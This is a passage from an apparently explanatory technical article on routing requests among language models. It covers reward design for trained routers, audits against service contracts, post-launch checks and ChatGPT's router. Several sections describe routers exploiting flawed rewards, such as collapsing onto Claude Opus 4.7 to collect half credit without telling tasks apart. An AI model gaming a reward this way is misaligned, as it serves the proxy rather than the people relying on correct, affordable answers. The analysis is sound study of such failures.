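|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's score) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
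| Nearest neighbour | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification (predicts the winner) | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

The preference comes almost entirely from the averages, which fits the suggestion in *The Routing Plateau* that routers mainly learn which models are good overall. The predictions can still be right, because if a router can't tell whether a question is easy, the model with the better record has the better chance of answering it correctly. A selector that ignores price should then choose that model.

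### A ranking that favours the cheaper of two equals

The remedy that Lai and colleagues propose, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models for each question. Training compares them in pairs. If one model did better than the other by more than a tolerance δ, the router should rank it higher. If the two were within δ of each other, it should rank the cheaper one higher. For each pair in which model i should rank above model j, the loss is

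log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the router's scores for the two models. The loss is small when sᵢ is well above sⱼ and grows when the order is wrong. Training also includes an ordinary prediction loss, so the scores stay tied to the models' actual results.

On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched the strongest model's performance at 89.1% of its cost. The best competing router needed 97.5%, so EquiRouter was 8.6% cheaper. The advantage claimed in the original paper was about 17% over the strongest earlier router. The result also depends on how the researchers split the data. They normally trained on 40% of the questions, but when they trained on 60%, two rivals were cheaper than EquiRouter, needing 88.7% and 90.7% of the strongest model's cost against its 91.9%.

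The rule for ties contributed little of the saving. On RouterBench, it saved 0.2 points, and EquiRouter still matched the strongest model at 89.3% of the cost without it. On the other three benchmarks, the rule saved 1.0 to 1.5 points. Most of EquiRouter's advantage must come from the pairwise training and from the way the network combines information about the question and the model.

A simpler remedy is to subtract a cost penalty from each model's score. When Lai and colleagues trained a router on penalised scores, it did not reach the strongest model's performance on any of the four benchmarks under the main split. But they chose one penalty per benchmark, and too high a penalty lowers the success rate, which may be why the router fell short. In LLMRouterBench, the researchers tried many cost weights, and Avengers-Pro matched GPT-5 at about a third lower cost, though the models and questions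 were different.

Another baseline appears to have collapsed in the opposite direction. It labelled each question with the cheapest of the best-performing models, and gave more weight to questions labelled with a cheap model. Trained on 60% of RouterBench, it scored 54% at best, while most other routers peaked at about 80%. A bigger budget didn't raise its score, as one would expect if it always chose the cheapest model.

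### Applied Compute's software-repair router

Becker and Garg built their router at Applied Compute, a company that trains AI models for businesses, and published the results in June 2026. This is the company's account of its own work, and it is unusually useful because it describes a reward that failed as well as the one they kept.

The router is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model much smaller than the three it chooses from. It reads the issue and can run read-only commands in the code repository before it picks a model to write the patch. Becker and Garg ran each of the three models three times on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and checked every patch with the task's tests.

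| Policy | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Always Nemotron 3 Ultra | 71.0% |
| Always GPT-5.5 | 77.6% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.4% |
| Best observed model for each task | 89.0% |

The last row overstates what a router could achieve, because it picks each winner after seeing the results of only three runs.

Each task was labelled with the model that had the highest pass rate, and ties went to the one with the lowest average cost. During training, the router earned 1 for choosing the labelled model, 0 for choosing either of the others and −1 for making no choice. Nemotron was by far the cheapest, so it won most ties. A router that always picked it would have earned the full reward on about three-quarters of the tasks.

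Becker and Garg therefore repeated tasks labelled Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 until each model had an equal share of the labels. They report that this helped the router learn when to choose the two expensive models. They also gave the router written guidance, drawn from the training tasks, that made Nemotron the default and listed clues that had proved useless, such as whether an issue includes an error trace.

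The training method, GRPO, makes it hard for a router to recover from collapse. It has the router choose a model for each task several times, eight times here, and reinforces the choices that earned more than the group's average reward. If all eight choices are the same, they all earn the same reward and the router learns nothing from the task. A router that already picks one model 99% of the time will pick it all eight times on about 92% of tasks.

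### Why half credit for ties led to Claude Opus 4.7

The reward is 0 for any model except the labelled one, even if another model did equally well. Becker and Garg tried a softer version, which gave 1 for the "unique oracle pick", 0.5 for a model that tied with it on pass rate and 0 otherwise. The router collapsed onto Claude Opus 4.7. They explain that Opus was the strongest model overall, so when several models tied for the best result, Opus was usually one of them. By always choosing it, the router could get half credit on much of the dataset without learning to tell tasks apart.

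A simplified example with two models shows when this happens. Suppose the models tie on 70 of 100 tasks, the cheap one does better on 5, and the strong one does better on 25. Becker and Garg don't specify whether the cheapest of the tied models earned a reward of 1 or 0.5, so the table covers both possibilities. The rebalanced data include three copies of each of the 25 tasks on which the strong model does better.

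| Data and reward | Always cheap | Always strong | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, labelled model only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Original data, half credit for the dearer tied model | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Original data, half credit for both tied models | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Rebalanced data, labelled model only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rebalanced data, half credit for the dearer tied model | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
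| Rebalanced data, half credit for both tied models | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

With half credit on rebalanced data, always choosing the strong model earns more than always choosing the cheap one under either rule. If both tied models earn 0.5, the same is true of the original data, and a perfect router earns only 0.03 to 0.05 more than one that always picks the strong model. Training then has little signal to learn from, because both models earn the same reward on the tasks where switching to the cheap one would save money.

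### A passing patch that earned nothing

The reward that Becker and Garg kept has the opposite fault. One of their examples is django-11211, an issue about how Django loads related database records when their identifiers have a particular format. The router classified the task as complex and chose Opus, whose patch passed the tests. But the label was Nemotron, whose patch had also passed, so the router received a reward of 0, the same as if Opus's patch had failed.

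The same rule can give the router full credit for a failure. If no model solves a task in any of its runs, all three tie at zero, and the tie goes to the cheapest, Nemotron. The router then gets a reward of 1 for choosing Nemotron, although the issue remains unfixed. Choosing the cheapest model is sensible when none can solve the task, but it earns the same reward as choosing the right model for a task that gets solved.

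Tests verified the outcomes in both cases, so no judge distorted them. The developers introduced the proxy afterwards, when they converted the outcomes into a reward for agreeing with a label. This kind of reward can rise while the router solves fewer tasks.

The next table compares this reward with three alternatives for a choice between Nemotron and Opus. It uses Becker and Garg's approximate costs of $0.39 a task for Nemotron and three times that, or $1.17, for Opus. In the last two columns, a solved task is worth $5, so each dollar spent subtracts 0.2 from the reward. The final column follows xRouter's formula, which gives failed tasks a reward of zero.

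| Which models pass, and the router's choice | Matches label | Half credit for ties | Success minus weighted cost | xRouter's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass, chose Nemotron | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Both pass, chose Opus (as in django-11211) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Only Opus passes, chose Opus | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Only Opus passes, chose Nemotron | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
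| Neither passes, chose Nemotron | 1 | 0.5 or 1 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Neither passes, chose Opus | 0 | 0.5 | −0.23 | 0 |

Choosing Opus for django-11211 instead of the cheaper model loses the full 1 under the label reward, but only 0.16 under success minus weighted cost, which is the value of the 78 cents wasted.

The label reward also doesn't depend on how much more the expensive model costs. Suppose 100 tasks look alike to the router. Both models always solve 60 of them, and only Opus solves the other 40. Nemotron gets 60 of the labels and Opus gets 40, so the router picks Nemotron every time and 40 tasks fail. Opus would solve those 40 for an extra $78, or $1.95 per additional solved task. Most companies would pay that for a working software fix. But the router would make the same choice whether Opus cost one cent or $100 more than Nemotron, because the only price information in the labels is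 which model is cheaper.

Becker and Garg chose the label reward because it gave a strong training signal and was easy to interpret. The signal is indeed stronger when both models pass, since the rewards for the right and wrong choices then differ by 1 instead of 0.16. But the label reward depends only on whether the router reproduces the oracle's choice on each task, and they write that the router's position on the trade-off between cost and quality matters more. They list expected utility and calibrated pass probabilities as ideas for future work.

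Subtracting cost from the reward doesn't prevent collapse by itself. Across all 497 tasks, Opus's pass rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Nemotron's, and it cost about 78 cents more per task. A router that learned only these averages would choose Opus for every task if a solved task was worth more than about $6.30, and Nemotron for every task if it was worth less.

### The missing comparison with a random mix

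Becker and Garg report that on held-out tasks their trained router passed about 76%, "essentially GPT-5.5's quality for about 25% less cost". They put GPT-5.5 and Opus at roughly three times Nemotron's $0.39 a task. At that price, the router cost about $0.88. They don't compare it with a random mix of Nemotron and Opus, but their figures allow a rough estimate:

| Policy | Pass rate | Cost per task |
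|---|---|---|
| Nemotron only | 71.0% | $0.39 |
| Random mix, 40% to Opus | 76% | $0.70 |
| Trained router | about 76% | about $0.88 |
| Random mix, 63% to Opus | 78.8% | $0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 only | 77.6% | about $1.17 |
| Opus only | 83.4% | about $1.17 |

On these figures, splitting tasks at random would match the router's pass rate for about 18 cents less, or achieve a pass rate nearly three percentage points higher at the same cost. GPT-5.5 is a weak baseline because Opus costs about the same and passes more often.

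This doesn't refute the result. The single-model pass rates come from all 497 tasks, while the router's pass rate and the costs come from the held-out tasks, which may be harder. If Nemotron had passed 68% of the held-out tasks and Opus 80%, the mix would cost about $0.91 to reach 76%, and the router would be slightly ahead. The costs are also rounded. If Opus cost a little over four times as much as Nemotron, rather than three times, the router and the mix would be about equal. Becker and Garg could settle this by plotting the random mix beside their router on the held-out tasks.

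When GPT-5.5, Opus and Nemotron acted as routers, none of them did better than the trained router. This is evidence that training improved the routing decisions, but a router can beat other routers and still do worse than a random mix of models.

### What the remedies cost

Class weighting makes rare labels count for more, either by repeating their tasks, as Becker and Garg did, or by multiplying their loss. The router then acts as though every model won equally often. Suppose 75% of the labels are Nemotron, 20% are Opus and 5% are GPT-5.5, but for one kind of request the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Rebalancing divides each model's share for that kind of request by its overall share, which gives 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0, so the router picks GPT-5.5, the model least likely to be the label. The router avoids collapse, but it does so by picking expensive models too often. If it outputs probabilities,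 the developer can undo the rebalancing by multiplying them by the overall shares, though that may also bring back the collapse.

Repeating tasks also repeats their errors. With these shares, each GPT-5.5 task would appear 15 times as often as each Nemotron task, yet most of GPT-5.5's sole wins in Becker and Garg's data depended on a single run.

Another remedy is an entropy bonus, the term with which Zeng and colleagues rewarded their router for spreading its choices across models. They wanted to stop it from settling early on a policy such as always calling the largest model. When they removed the bonus, a combined measure of quality and cost fell from 0.844 to 0.824, so in their test it made only a modest difference. With two models and a bonus of weight β, the best policy chooses the higher-earning model with probability

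1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/β))

where Δ is the difference in expected reward. At β = 0.1, a model that earns 0.2 more gets 88% of the requests, and one that earns 0.05 more gets 62%. The rest go to the worse model. Developers can avoid most of this cost by reducing the bonus late in training, or by always taking the router's most likely choice once it is in service. But the bonus doesn't change which model earns the most. Under Becker and Garg's half-credit reward, that would often still have been Opus.

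Soft labels divide the credit for a task among the models that solved it. In *Breaking the Tie*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) group similar requests into clusters and give a larger share to the models that solve more of the cluster. They want to stop a weak model's lucky answer from counting as much as a specialist's. They use "routing collapse" to mean the loss of accuracy that such answers cause, not sending everything to one model. The credit is proportional to exp(cluster score), so the split depends heavily on the scale of the score. If two models solve 60 and 55 of a cluster's 100 requests, raw counts would give the better one 99% of the credit, while success rates would give it 51%. The labels ignore price, so they don't address overpayment. Adding a model to the pool means recalculating the label of every request that it answers correctly.

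Predicting each model's success separately requires no tie-breaking rule, because a task that two models pass counts as a success for both. The developer needs results from every model on every training task, but Becker and Garg already had them from nearly 4,500 runs. The predictions must also be accurate as probabilities, because the selector weighs them against cost.

Predicting each model's score separately doesn't prevent collapse onto the strongest model either. The regression routers that Lai and colleagues tested worked this way, yet they favoured the more expensive of two equally good models 97.6% of the time. An operator who uses such predictions still has to penalise cost when the router chooses a model, and to set that penalty according to what a solved task is worth.

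## Choosing a router that will keep its promised quality

A trained router's error rate and running cost depend on the setting of its cost weight or threshold. Testing every setting and deploying the cheapest one that meets the quality limit favours settings that passed by luck, because the cheapest settings tend to have true error rates close to the limit or above it.

### How a bad setting passes the test

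Suppose an operator will accept at most 30% wrong answers. The operator tests five settings on 200 requests each and approves any setting with 60 or fewer errors.

| Setting | Cost of 1,000 requests | True error rate | Chance of passing | Chance of being the cheapest to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 34% | 13% | 13% |
| B | $12 | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| C | $14 | 32% | 30% | 21% |
| D | $16 | 31% | 41% | 20% |
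| E | $20 | 27% | 85% | 24% |

Only E meets the limit. Each of the other four would probably fail if tested alone, yet the operator has a 72% chance of deploying one of them. Whichever setting the operator deploys will have had an error rate of 30% or less in the test.

These figures assume a separate sample for each setting. Operators usually test every setting on the same requests, so an easy sample can help several settings pass together. That lowers the chance of a bad choice, but not below 41%, which is D's chance of passing. A larger test helps most with the settings furthest over the limit. With 2,000 requests, C would pass only 3% of the time, but D would still pass 17%.

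### How often the cheapest passing router broke its contract

*When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on stored results from RouterBench. The routers could decline a request as well as choose a model, so each service contract set both a maximum error rate among answered requests (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum share of requests answered (40% or 60%).

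The data covered 19 task families, 12 of them subjects from MMLU. The researchers split each family at random 20 times, each time using 20% of the requests to build a menu of policies, another 20% to audit them and the other 60% to test the policy they chose. The policies were simple rules based on prompt length and confidence thresholds. The researchers fixed the menu and the contracts before the audit.

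The cheapest policy that passed the audit was deployed in 91.82% of the combinations of family, split, contract and scoring method. It violated its contract on the test data in 32.22% of those deployments. Under the strictest contract, which allowed at most 30% errors and required answers to at least 60% of requests, it failed in 652 of 1,236 deployments (53%).

The average violation was 3.15 percentage points and the median was 1.94. Some of the smaller violations must be due to chance in the test, since a router whose true error rate is exactly at the limit will exceed it in about half of all samples. Chance is less likely to explain the largest tenth, which were at least 7.39 points.

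Routers more often answered too few requests than made too many errors. Of all opportunities, 16.64% ended with a router that failed only by answering too few requests, 10.83% with one that failed only by making too many errors, and 2.15% with one that did both. This is probably partly because the study counts a declined request as costing nothing, so a policy looks cheaper as it declines more requests, until it reaches the contract's minimum for answered requests.

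Choosing a policy on one sample and auditing it on another removes the bias from picking the luckiest result, but a policy slightly over the limit can still pass a single audit. When Hu, Zhan and colleagues tried this, they deployed a router in 63.00% of opportunities, and 21.08% of those routers broke their contracts.

Learned routers failed about as often as the simple rules. The researchers tested a nearest-neighbour router with 48 settings, using 11 models and ten datasets from LLMRouterBench. The cheapest setting that passed the audit broke its contract in 334 of 983 deployments, or 34%. On SWE-bench, it failed in 30 of 40 deployments.

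### Choosing with a safety margin

The remedy that Hu, Zhan and colleagues propose is called Menu-Aware Routing Commitment, or MARC. Its practical version, MARC-P, works as follows:

1. Fix the menu, the contract and the procedure's own settings before the audit.
2. Audit every policy and record its error rate, the share of requests it answers and its cost.
3. Draw 1,000 new samples from the audit records, with replacement, and recalculate both rates in each. The pessimistic error rate is the level that 90% of the samples stay below, and the pessimistic share answered is the level that 90% stay above.
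4. Keep the policies whose pessimistic figures beat both limits by at least 5 points.
5. Drop any that cost over 25% more than the cheapest of these.
6. Deploy the policy with the most room to spare, adding together its distances from the two limits. If no policy survived step 4, deploy nothing.

For a contract with at most 30% errors and at least 60% of requests answered, an audit of 400 requests might give these results:

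| Policy | Errors: measured / pessimistic | Answered: measured / pessimistic | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 29% / 33% | 66% / 63% | $1.00 | Fails step 4 |
| Q | 21% / 24% | 70% / 67% | $2.00 | Qualifies with 6 + 7 = 13 points to spare |
| R | 17% / 20% | 72% / 69% | $2.40 | Deployed, with 10 + 9 = 19 points to spare |
| S | 12% / 14% | 90% / 88% | $4.00 | Too expensive |

An operator who deployed the cheapest policy that passed the audit would choose P. In the RouterBench study, MARC-P chose a different policy in 77.11% of opportunities, kept P in 8.68% and deployed nothing in 14.21%.

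A simpler alternative is a fixed margin, which skips the resampling and requires the measured rates to beat both limits by a set number of points. Formal risk control is stricter. One such method, Learn-then-Test, assumes that a policy breaks the contract and approves it only if the audit result would be very unlikely under that assumption. It requires stronger evidence for each policy when it tests more of them, which keeps the chance of approving any bad policy below a chosen level, here 10%. Pareto Testing avoids this stricter requirement by using separate data to order the policies, testing them in that order and stopping at the first failure.

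MARC-P has no such guarantee, because it calculates its bounds for one policy at a time and does not correct for choosing among many. Another version, MARC-S, makes that correction. In each resample, it finds the largest drop in any policy's margin. It then subtracts a high value from among these drops from every policy's measured margin. Its guarantee holds only as the audit becomes very large.

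| Procedure | Deployed a router | Broke the contract, of those deployed | Cost per request (cheapest to pass = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest to pass the audit | 91.82% | 32.22% | 1.0 |
| Fixed margin, 5 points | 87.72% | 7.25% | 1.4 |
| Fixed margin, 10 points | 86.32% | 1.78% | 2.3 |
| Fixed margin, 15 points | 82.74% | 0.38% | 3.3 |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% | 2.4 |
| Pareto Testing | 84.41% | 0.60% | 3.0 |
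| Learn-then-Test | 78.38% | 0.12% | 3.2 |
| MARC-S, 5-point margin | 68.03% | none observed | 2.6 |

MARC-P does little better here than a fixed 10-point margin, which is much easier to apply. Its advantage is larger when the audit is small. In a separate experiment, with an audit of 10% of the data, MARC-P deployed a router that broke its contract in 1.34% of all opportunities, compared with 4.01% for the 10-point margin. With an audit of 40%, the rates were 0.42% and 0.44%. Without a margin, increasing the audit from 10% to 40% lowered the rate only from 23.60% to 17.60%.

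All the procedures deployed learned routers less often. The 5-point margin failed in 113 of 922 deployments (12.3%), MARC-P in 31 of 828 (3.7%) and Learn-then-Test in 2 of 616 (0.3%). However, Learn-then-Test deployed a router in only about half of the opportunities. MARC-P approved no settings on SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam.

These margins suit contracts that allow 30% to 70% of answers to be wrong, which few paying customers would accept. If a contract allowed 5% errors, a 5-point margin would require the audit to find no errors. An operator with a strict limit needs a smaller margin and a larger audit to support it.

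### What the extra reliability costs

The routers that MARC-P deployed cost about 2.4 times as much per request as those chosen by taking the cheapest router that passed. MARC-P declined to deploy a router more often, so the comparison covers somewhat different opportunities. Where both procedures deployed a router, the difference in cost was about a third larger than in the overall comparison.

Hu, Zhan and colleagues did not include the cost of deploying no router. The operator would still have to handle the requests, perhaps by sending them all to the best single model, and would lose whatever a router would have saved. Requests that a deployed router declines also need an answer from somewhere, but the study counts the cost of handling them as zero.

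The researchers calculated total costs under some hypothetical penalties. When a broken contract cost about twice as much as the cheapest router's average request, choosing the cheapest router that passed had the lowest total cost. When that penalty was 100 times higher, the same choice had by far the highest total cost. Learn-then-Test was then the best choice if deploying nothing cost little, and MARC-P was best if it cost more. An operator therefore needs to know roughly what a broken contract and deploying nothing would each cost before choosing a procedure.

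### PROTEUS and a penalty for missing the target

An operator could also train the router to aim for a stated accuracy. Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026), in *PROTEUS*, built a router that takes an accuracy target as an input alongside the request, so that one trained router can serve customers with different targets. During training, it earns

reward = success − α × cost + penalty × (success − target)

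and after every few batches of training requests, the penalty changes:

new penalty = old penalty + 0.4 × (target − accuracy on the batch)

The penalty cannot fall below zero. If the target is 90% and the router gets 80% of a batch right, the penalty rises by 0.04. A higher penalty gives success more weight relative to cost, so at a penalty of 1, success counts twice as much as it would with no penalty. When the router beats its target, the penalty falls and saving money matters more. By training on many targets, the router learns how much quality to pay for at each one. After training, the penalty stays fixed at 1, so a deployed router does not correct itself if its accuracy drops.

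In its developers' tests on held-out data, PROTEUS met every target, from 85% to 91% on RouterBench and from 85% to 95% on SPROUT, a set of 45,000 requests with results from 14 models. It exceeded the targets by 1.3 to 6.3 points on average, depending on the benchmark and the range of targets. Its cost varied 3.7-fold across the targets on RouterBench and 9.5-fold on SPROUT, so it was adjusting its routing to the target. OmniRouter, another router trained with this kind of penalty, met 22% of the targets on RouterBench and none on SPROUT.

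The penalty seems to explain only a small part of this success. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.27 points on RouterBench and 0.53 on SPROUT, while PROTEUS exceeded its targets by an average of 2.1 and 4.0 points. PROTEUS met most of its targets because it was very accurate at every setting. It averaged 90.1% on RouterBench and 94.0% on SPROUT, which is surprising because the best of the 21 methods in *The Routing Plateau* reached 80.4% and 86.9% on versions of the same benchmarks. Differences in data splits and scoring might account for part of the gap, but a lead this large needs independent confirmation.

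When Bhatti and colleagues changed the target during a run of 1,000 requests, PROTEUS met it 77% of the time on RouterBench and 82% to 86% on SPROUT. Some of the RouterBench misses were unavoidable, because the targets went as high as 95% and even the oracle scores only 91.4%.

### Thresholds that limit the error rate

Conformal methods use a sample of labelled requests to set a router's threshold so that a stated error limit holds for new requests. The limit holds even if the router's predictions are poor, but the router then has to use the expensive model more often.

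Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when the predicted reduction in the chance of error reaches a threshold. With n labelled requests, they choose the highest threshold for which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ error limit

Adding 1 treats the next, unseen request as an error. With 999 labelled requests and a limit of 30%, the router may make at most 299 errors on them.

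They tested this on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-4B as the smaller model and Qwen3-32B, reasoning at length, as the strong one. At error limits of 25%, 30% and 35%, the average error rates matched the limits, and the router sent 78%, 48% and 25% of requests to the strong model. It used 12% to 19% less computation than a random mix of the two models with the same error rate. Its predictions rely on the internal states of both models, so an operator who can reach them only through a provider's interface could not copy this version. The reported computation covers only the model that answers and excludes the computation used to read each request with the other model.

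*Conformal Arbitrage* describes a method that sets a threshold between two models in a similar way and works through an ordinary provider's interface. The method was also more accurate than random routing at the same cost.

A guarantee on the average error rate still allows some routers to exceed the limit, because an unlucky calibration sample can produce a threshold that is too lenient. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for simple predictive models, under which the deployed threshold meets the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses exact confidence limits for a proportion. For example, if a cheap model makes no errors on 59 independent requests, an operator can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 5%. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free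 Safety Guarantees*, apply the method to language models. Their gate uses a request's embedding to decide whether to send the request to the cheap model. Across ten RouterBench models, whether the gate could safely send requests to a cheap model depended on both the model and the task.

*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) selects a set of models for each request and combines their answers by voting. It guarantees that the set will contain at least one model with the right answer in, say, 90% of cases, but the vote can still produce a wrong answer. With seven small models on four benchmarks, the best version of RACER gave the right answer 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for the best router on its own. The set can also include an option to abstain, which counts as correct when every model is wrong. But the system abstains only if the set contains no models, so a case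 can count as a success even when the user receives a wrong answer.

| Method | What it promises to limit | What the promise assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, with a fallback that never fails | The average error rate | New requests resemble the labelled ones |
| Joshi and colleagues, with a fallback that can fail | The average error rate, plus an excess that shrinks as the sample grows | Independent requests from one source, a cheap model above the limit and a strong one below it, and an average benefit from switching at every score |
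| Uddin and Bauer | The cheap model's failure rate on requests it receives | New requests come from the same source as the labelled ones |
| Hao and colleagues | The chance that the set contains neither a right model nor a correct option to abstain | New requests resemble the labelled ones |
| Learn-then-Test | The chance of approving a policy that breaks its contract | Audited and new requests come from the same source |
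| PROTEUS | Nothing formally | |

For the labelled requests to "resemble" the new one, they must be exchangeable with it, which means that shuffling the order of all the requests would not change the probability of any result. Labelled requests collected in March may not be exchangeable with requests served in September. Qwen3-32B is itself wrong on 23.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so the second row of the table applies to the test by Joshi and colleagues, who do not claim to have verified that row's assumptions for the test. Every guarantee in the table also covers only errors as recorded in the labels, so a bad router could be certified if the labels came from a biased judge.

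### Checks after launch

A change in traffic can push the error rate above the promised limit even if the router and the models stay the same. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a router's error rate is 5% on billing questions and 40% on legal questions. If 90% of the traffic is billing questions and 10% is legal questions, the overall error rate is 8.5%. If the mix shifts to 70% billing and 30% legal, it rises to 15.5%.

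Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much worse a model chosen on old requests can do when new kinds of request arrive. They chose the model with the fewest harmful outputs on one part of a safety benchmark, then compared it with the model that did best on another part. When they split the requests at random, the chosen model's rate of harmful outputs on the second part was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best model's. When the second part contained only new categories of request, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points. They tested the choice of a single model, but an operator who chooses router settings on old requests runs the same risk.

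Such losses are hard to detect from ordinary logs, which record only the chosen model's result. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) presents a correction for the resulting bias when training on such logs, but an operator can avoid much of the problem by sending a small random sample of requests to every model in the pool. If an average request costs $0.40 through the router and $2.00 to run on all the models, sampling 1% of requests adds 4% to the bill. For agents that send emails or change records, the extra attempts have to run in a copy of the system so that the real task isn't carried out several times.

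The operator then needs to check the sampled answers using tests or experts that played no part in training the router. Small samples reveal only large problems. If a router's error rate has risen to 12% and the limit is 10%, the operator needs roughly 700 checked answers to have an even chance of showing the breach with 95% confidence. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If a weekly check wrongly signals a breach 5% of the time, there is a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the router always stays exactly at its limit.

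Some changes require a new audit immediately. When a provider updates a model, the old results for that model become unreliable. A price change does not change any setting's error rate, but it can make a different setting the cheapest, and an operator who switches to it is again selecting from a menu of settings. A setting that passed the old audit by luck would pass it again, so the operator needs to audit the new choice on fresh requests.

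Researchers have tested pre-launch checks far more thoroughly than post-launch checks. Hu, Zhan and colleagues recommend monitoring, a safe fallback and a new audit when traffic changes, but their experiments use random splits of stored results and cover only the decision to deploy. Bhatti and colleagues suggest labelling periodic samples of PROTEUS's traffic and updating the router if its accuracy drifts, but they tested neither. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) tests a router that adjusts as feedback arrives, keeping a running total of how far user satisfaction has fallen short of a target. The paper reports that the router cut costs while maintaining the required quality, including on a real routing task. However, the feedback measures user satisfaction, and users can be satisfied with wrong answers.

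## Who sets the objective in commercial routers

A company that routes its own requests pays for the models and suffers from the failures, so it has good reason to choose the cost weight λ carefully. In a commercial product, different parties pay for the models and suffer from the failures. The user wants good answers quickly. The router's operator also wants low costs and users who keep coming back. Each model provider wants traffic because it earns money from the requests its models handle.

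### Three parties and one routing policy

Suppose a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee and asks 100 questions. A fast model costs the operator 1 cent per question, and a reasoning model costs 10 cents and takes a minute. The router sends the 20 hardest questions to the reasoning model.

| Policy | Right answers | Operator's cost | User's waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model only | 80 | $1.00 | almost none |
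| Router | 88 | $2.80 | 20 minutes |
| Reasoning model only | 90 | $10.00 | 100 minutes |

The router gives the subscriber eight more right answers than the fast model alone, at no extra charge but with 20 more minutes of waiting. The operator spends $1.80 on those answers and recovers it only if they persuade the subscriber to stay. If subscribers notice the delay more than the errors, the operator could lose money and customers by running the router. An outside company that supplied the reasoning model and charged per question would earn the most under the third policy.

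The operator sets λ, and the user usually can't see it. In the earlier example of a hard request, a λ of 0.5 was enough to make the router choose a model with a 30% chance of success over one with 80%. A subscriber on a flat fee would not accept that lower chance of success, because only the operator saves money.

The conflict also depends on how the operator charges. An operator with flat-fee subscribers saves money by routing to cheap models, while one that took a percentage of its customers' spending would earn more by routing to expensive ones. Both arrangements give an operator a reason to route against its users' interests, but they are not evidence that any particular operator does so.

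### ChatGPT's router and its training signals

OpenAI both operates ChatGPT and provides its models. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users switching models, how often users preferred each response, and measured correctness.

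Of these signals, only measured correctness resembles a verified outcome, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it measured or weighted correctness. Switching is a useful signal when a user sees that an answer is poor and asks a stronger model. But a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch, so switching data misses the most convincing errors. Preference rates have the same weakness as other votes. The card doesn't mention cost or retention as training signals, but it introduces its list of signals with "including", so they may still be among them.

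Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented GPT-5's router as a replacement for a menu of models that he called a "very confusing mess". After the launch, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users felt they had lost control. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing, raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o, the earlier main model, for some paying users. It also let people choose a mode, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Users could now hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had answered.

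The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports figures that Altman gave shortly after the launch. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. The rise is evidence against some users' suspicion that OpenAI was using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models, because a router designed mainly for that purpose would be unlikely to produce it. However, before the launch people had to find a reasoning model in the menu, so the comparison shows only that the new system used reasoning more, not whether it did so for the right questions or whether the answers improved.

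### Why OpenAI removed the router for most users

On 11 December 2025 (Storyboard18, *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant*, 2025), OpenAI stopped switching automatically to reasoning for users of the Free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. After that, they got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

In a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI said it made the change "to maximise choice". But it also said free users could "still" choose reasoning, which implies that they already had that option. The change gave them more control over when to wait, but they could no longer leave the decision to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also told WIRED that user feedback indicated people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience.

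The same article gives a different explanation from an unnamed source familiar with the situation, who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, a measure OpenAI watches closely. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Both this explanation and OpenAI's could be true, since people who dislike waiting might complain and also visit less often. However, the claim comes from a single anonymous source, without published figures.

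The Decoder adds that sending more questions to reasoning models costs OpenAI money. That would have given the company a financial reason to remove the router, but the article doesn't attribute it to OpenAI or to the unnamed source. Cost is therefore only a possible reason for the removal, alongside the reported concern about engagement.

None of these explanations is about correctness. In the example of 100 questions, switching the router off would give the subscriber eight fewer right answers, but the number of daily users might still go up. An operator that chose its routing policy by that number would treat the change as an improvement.

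### Conversations about distress

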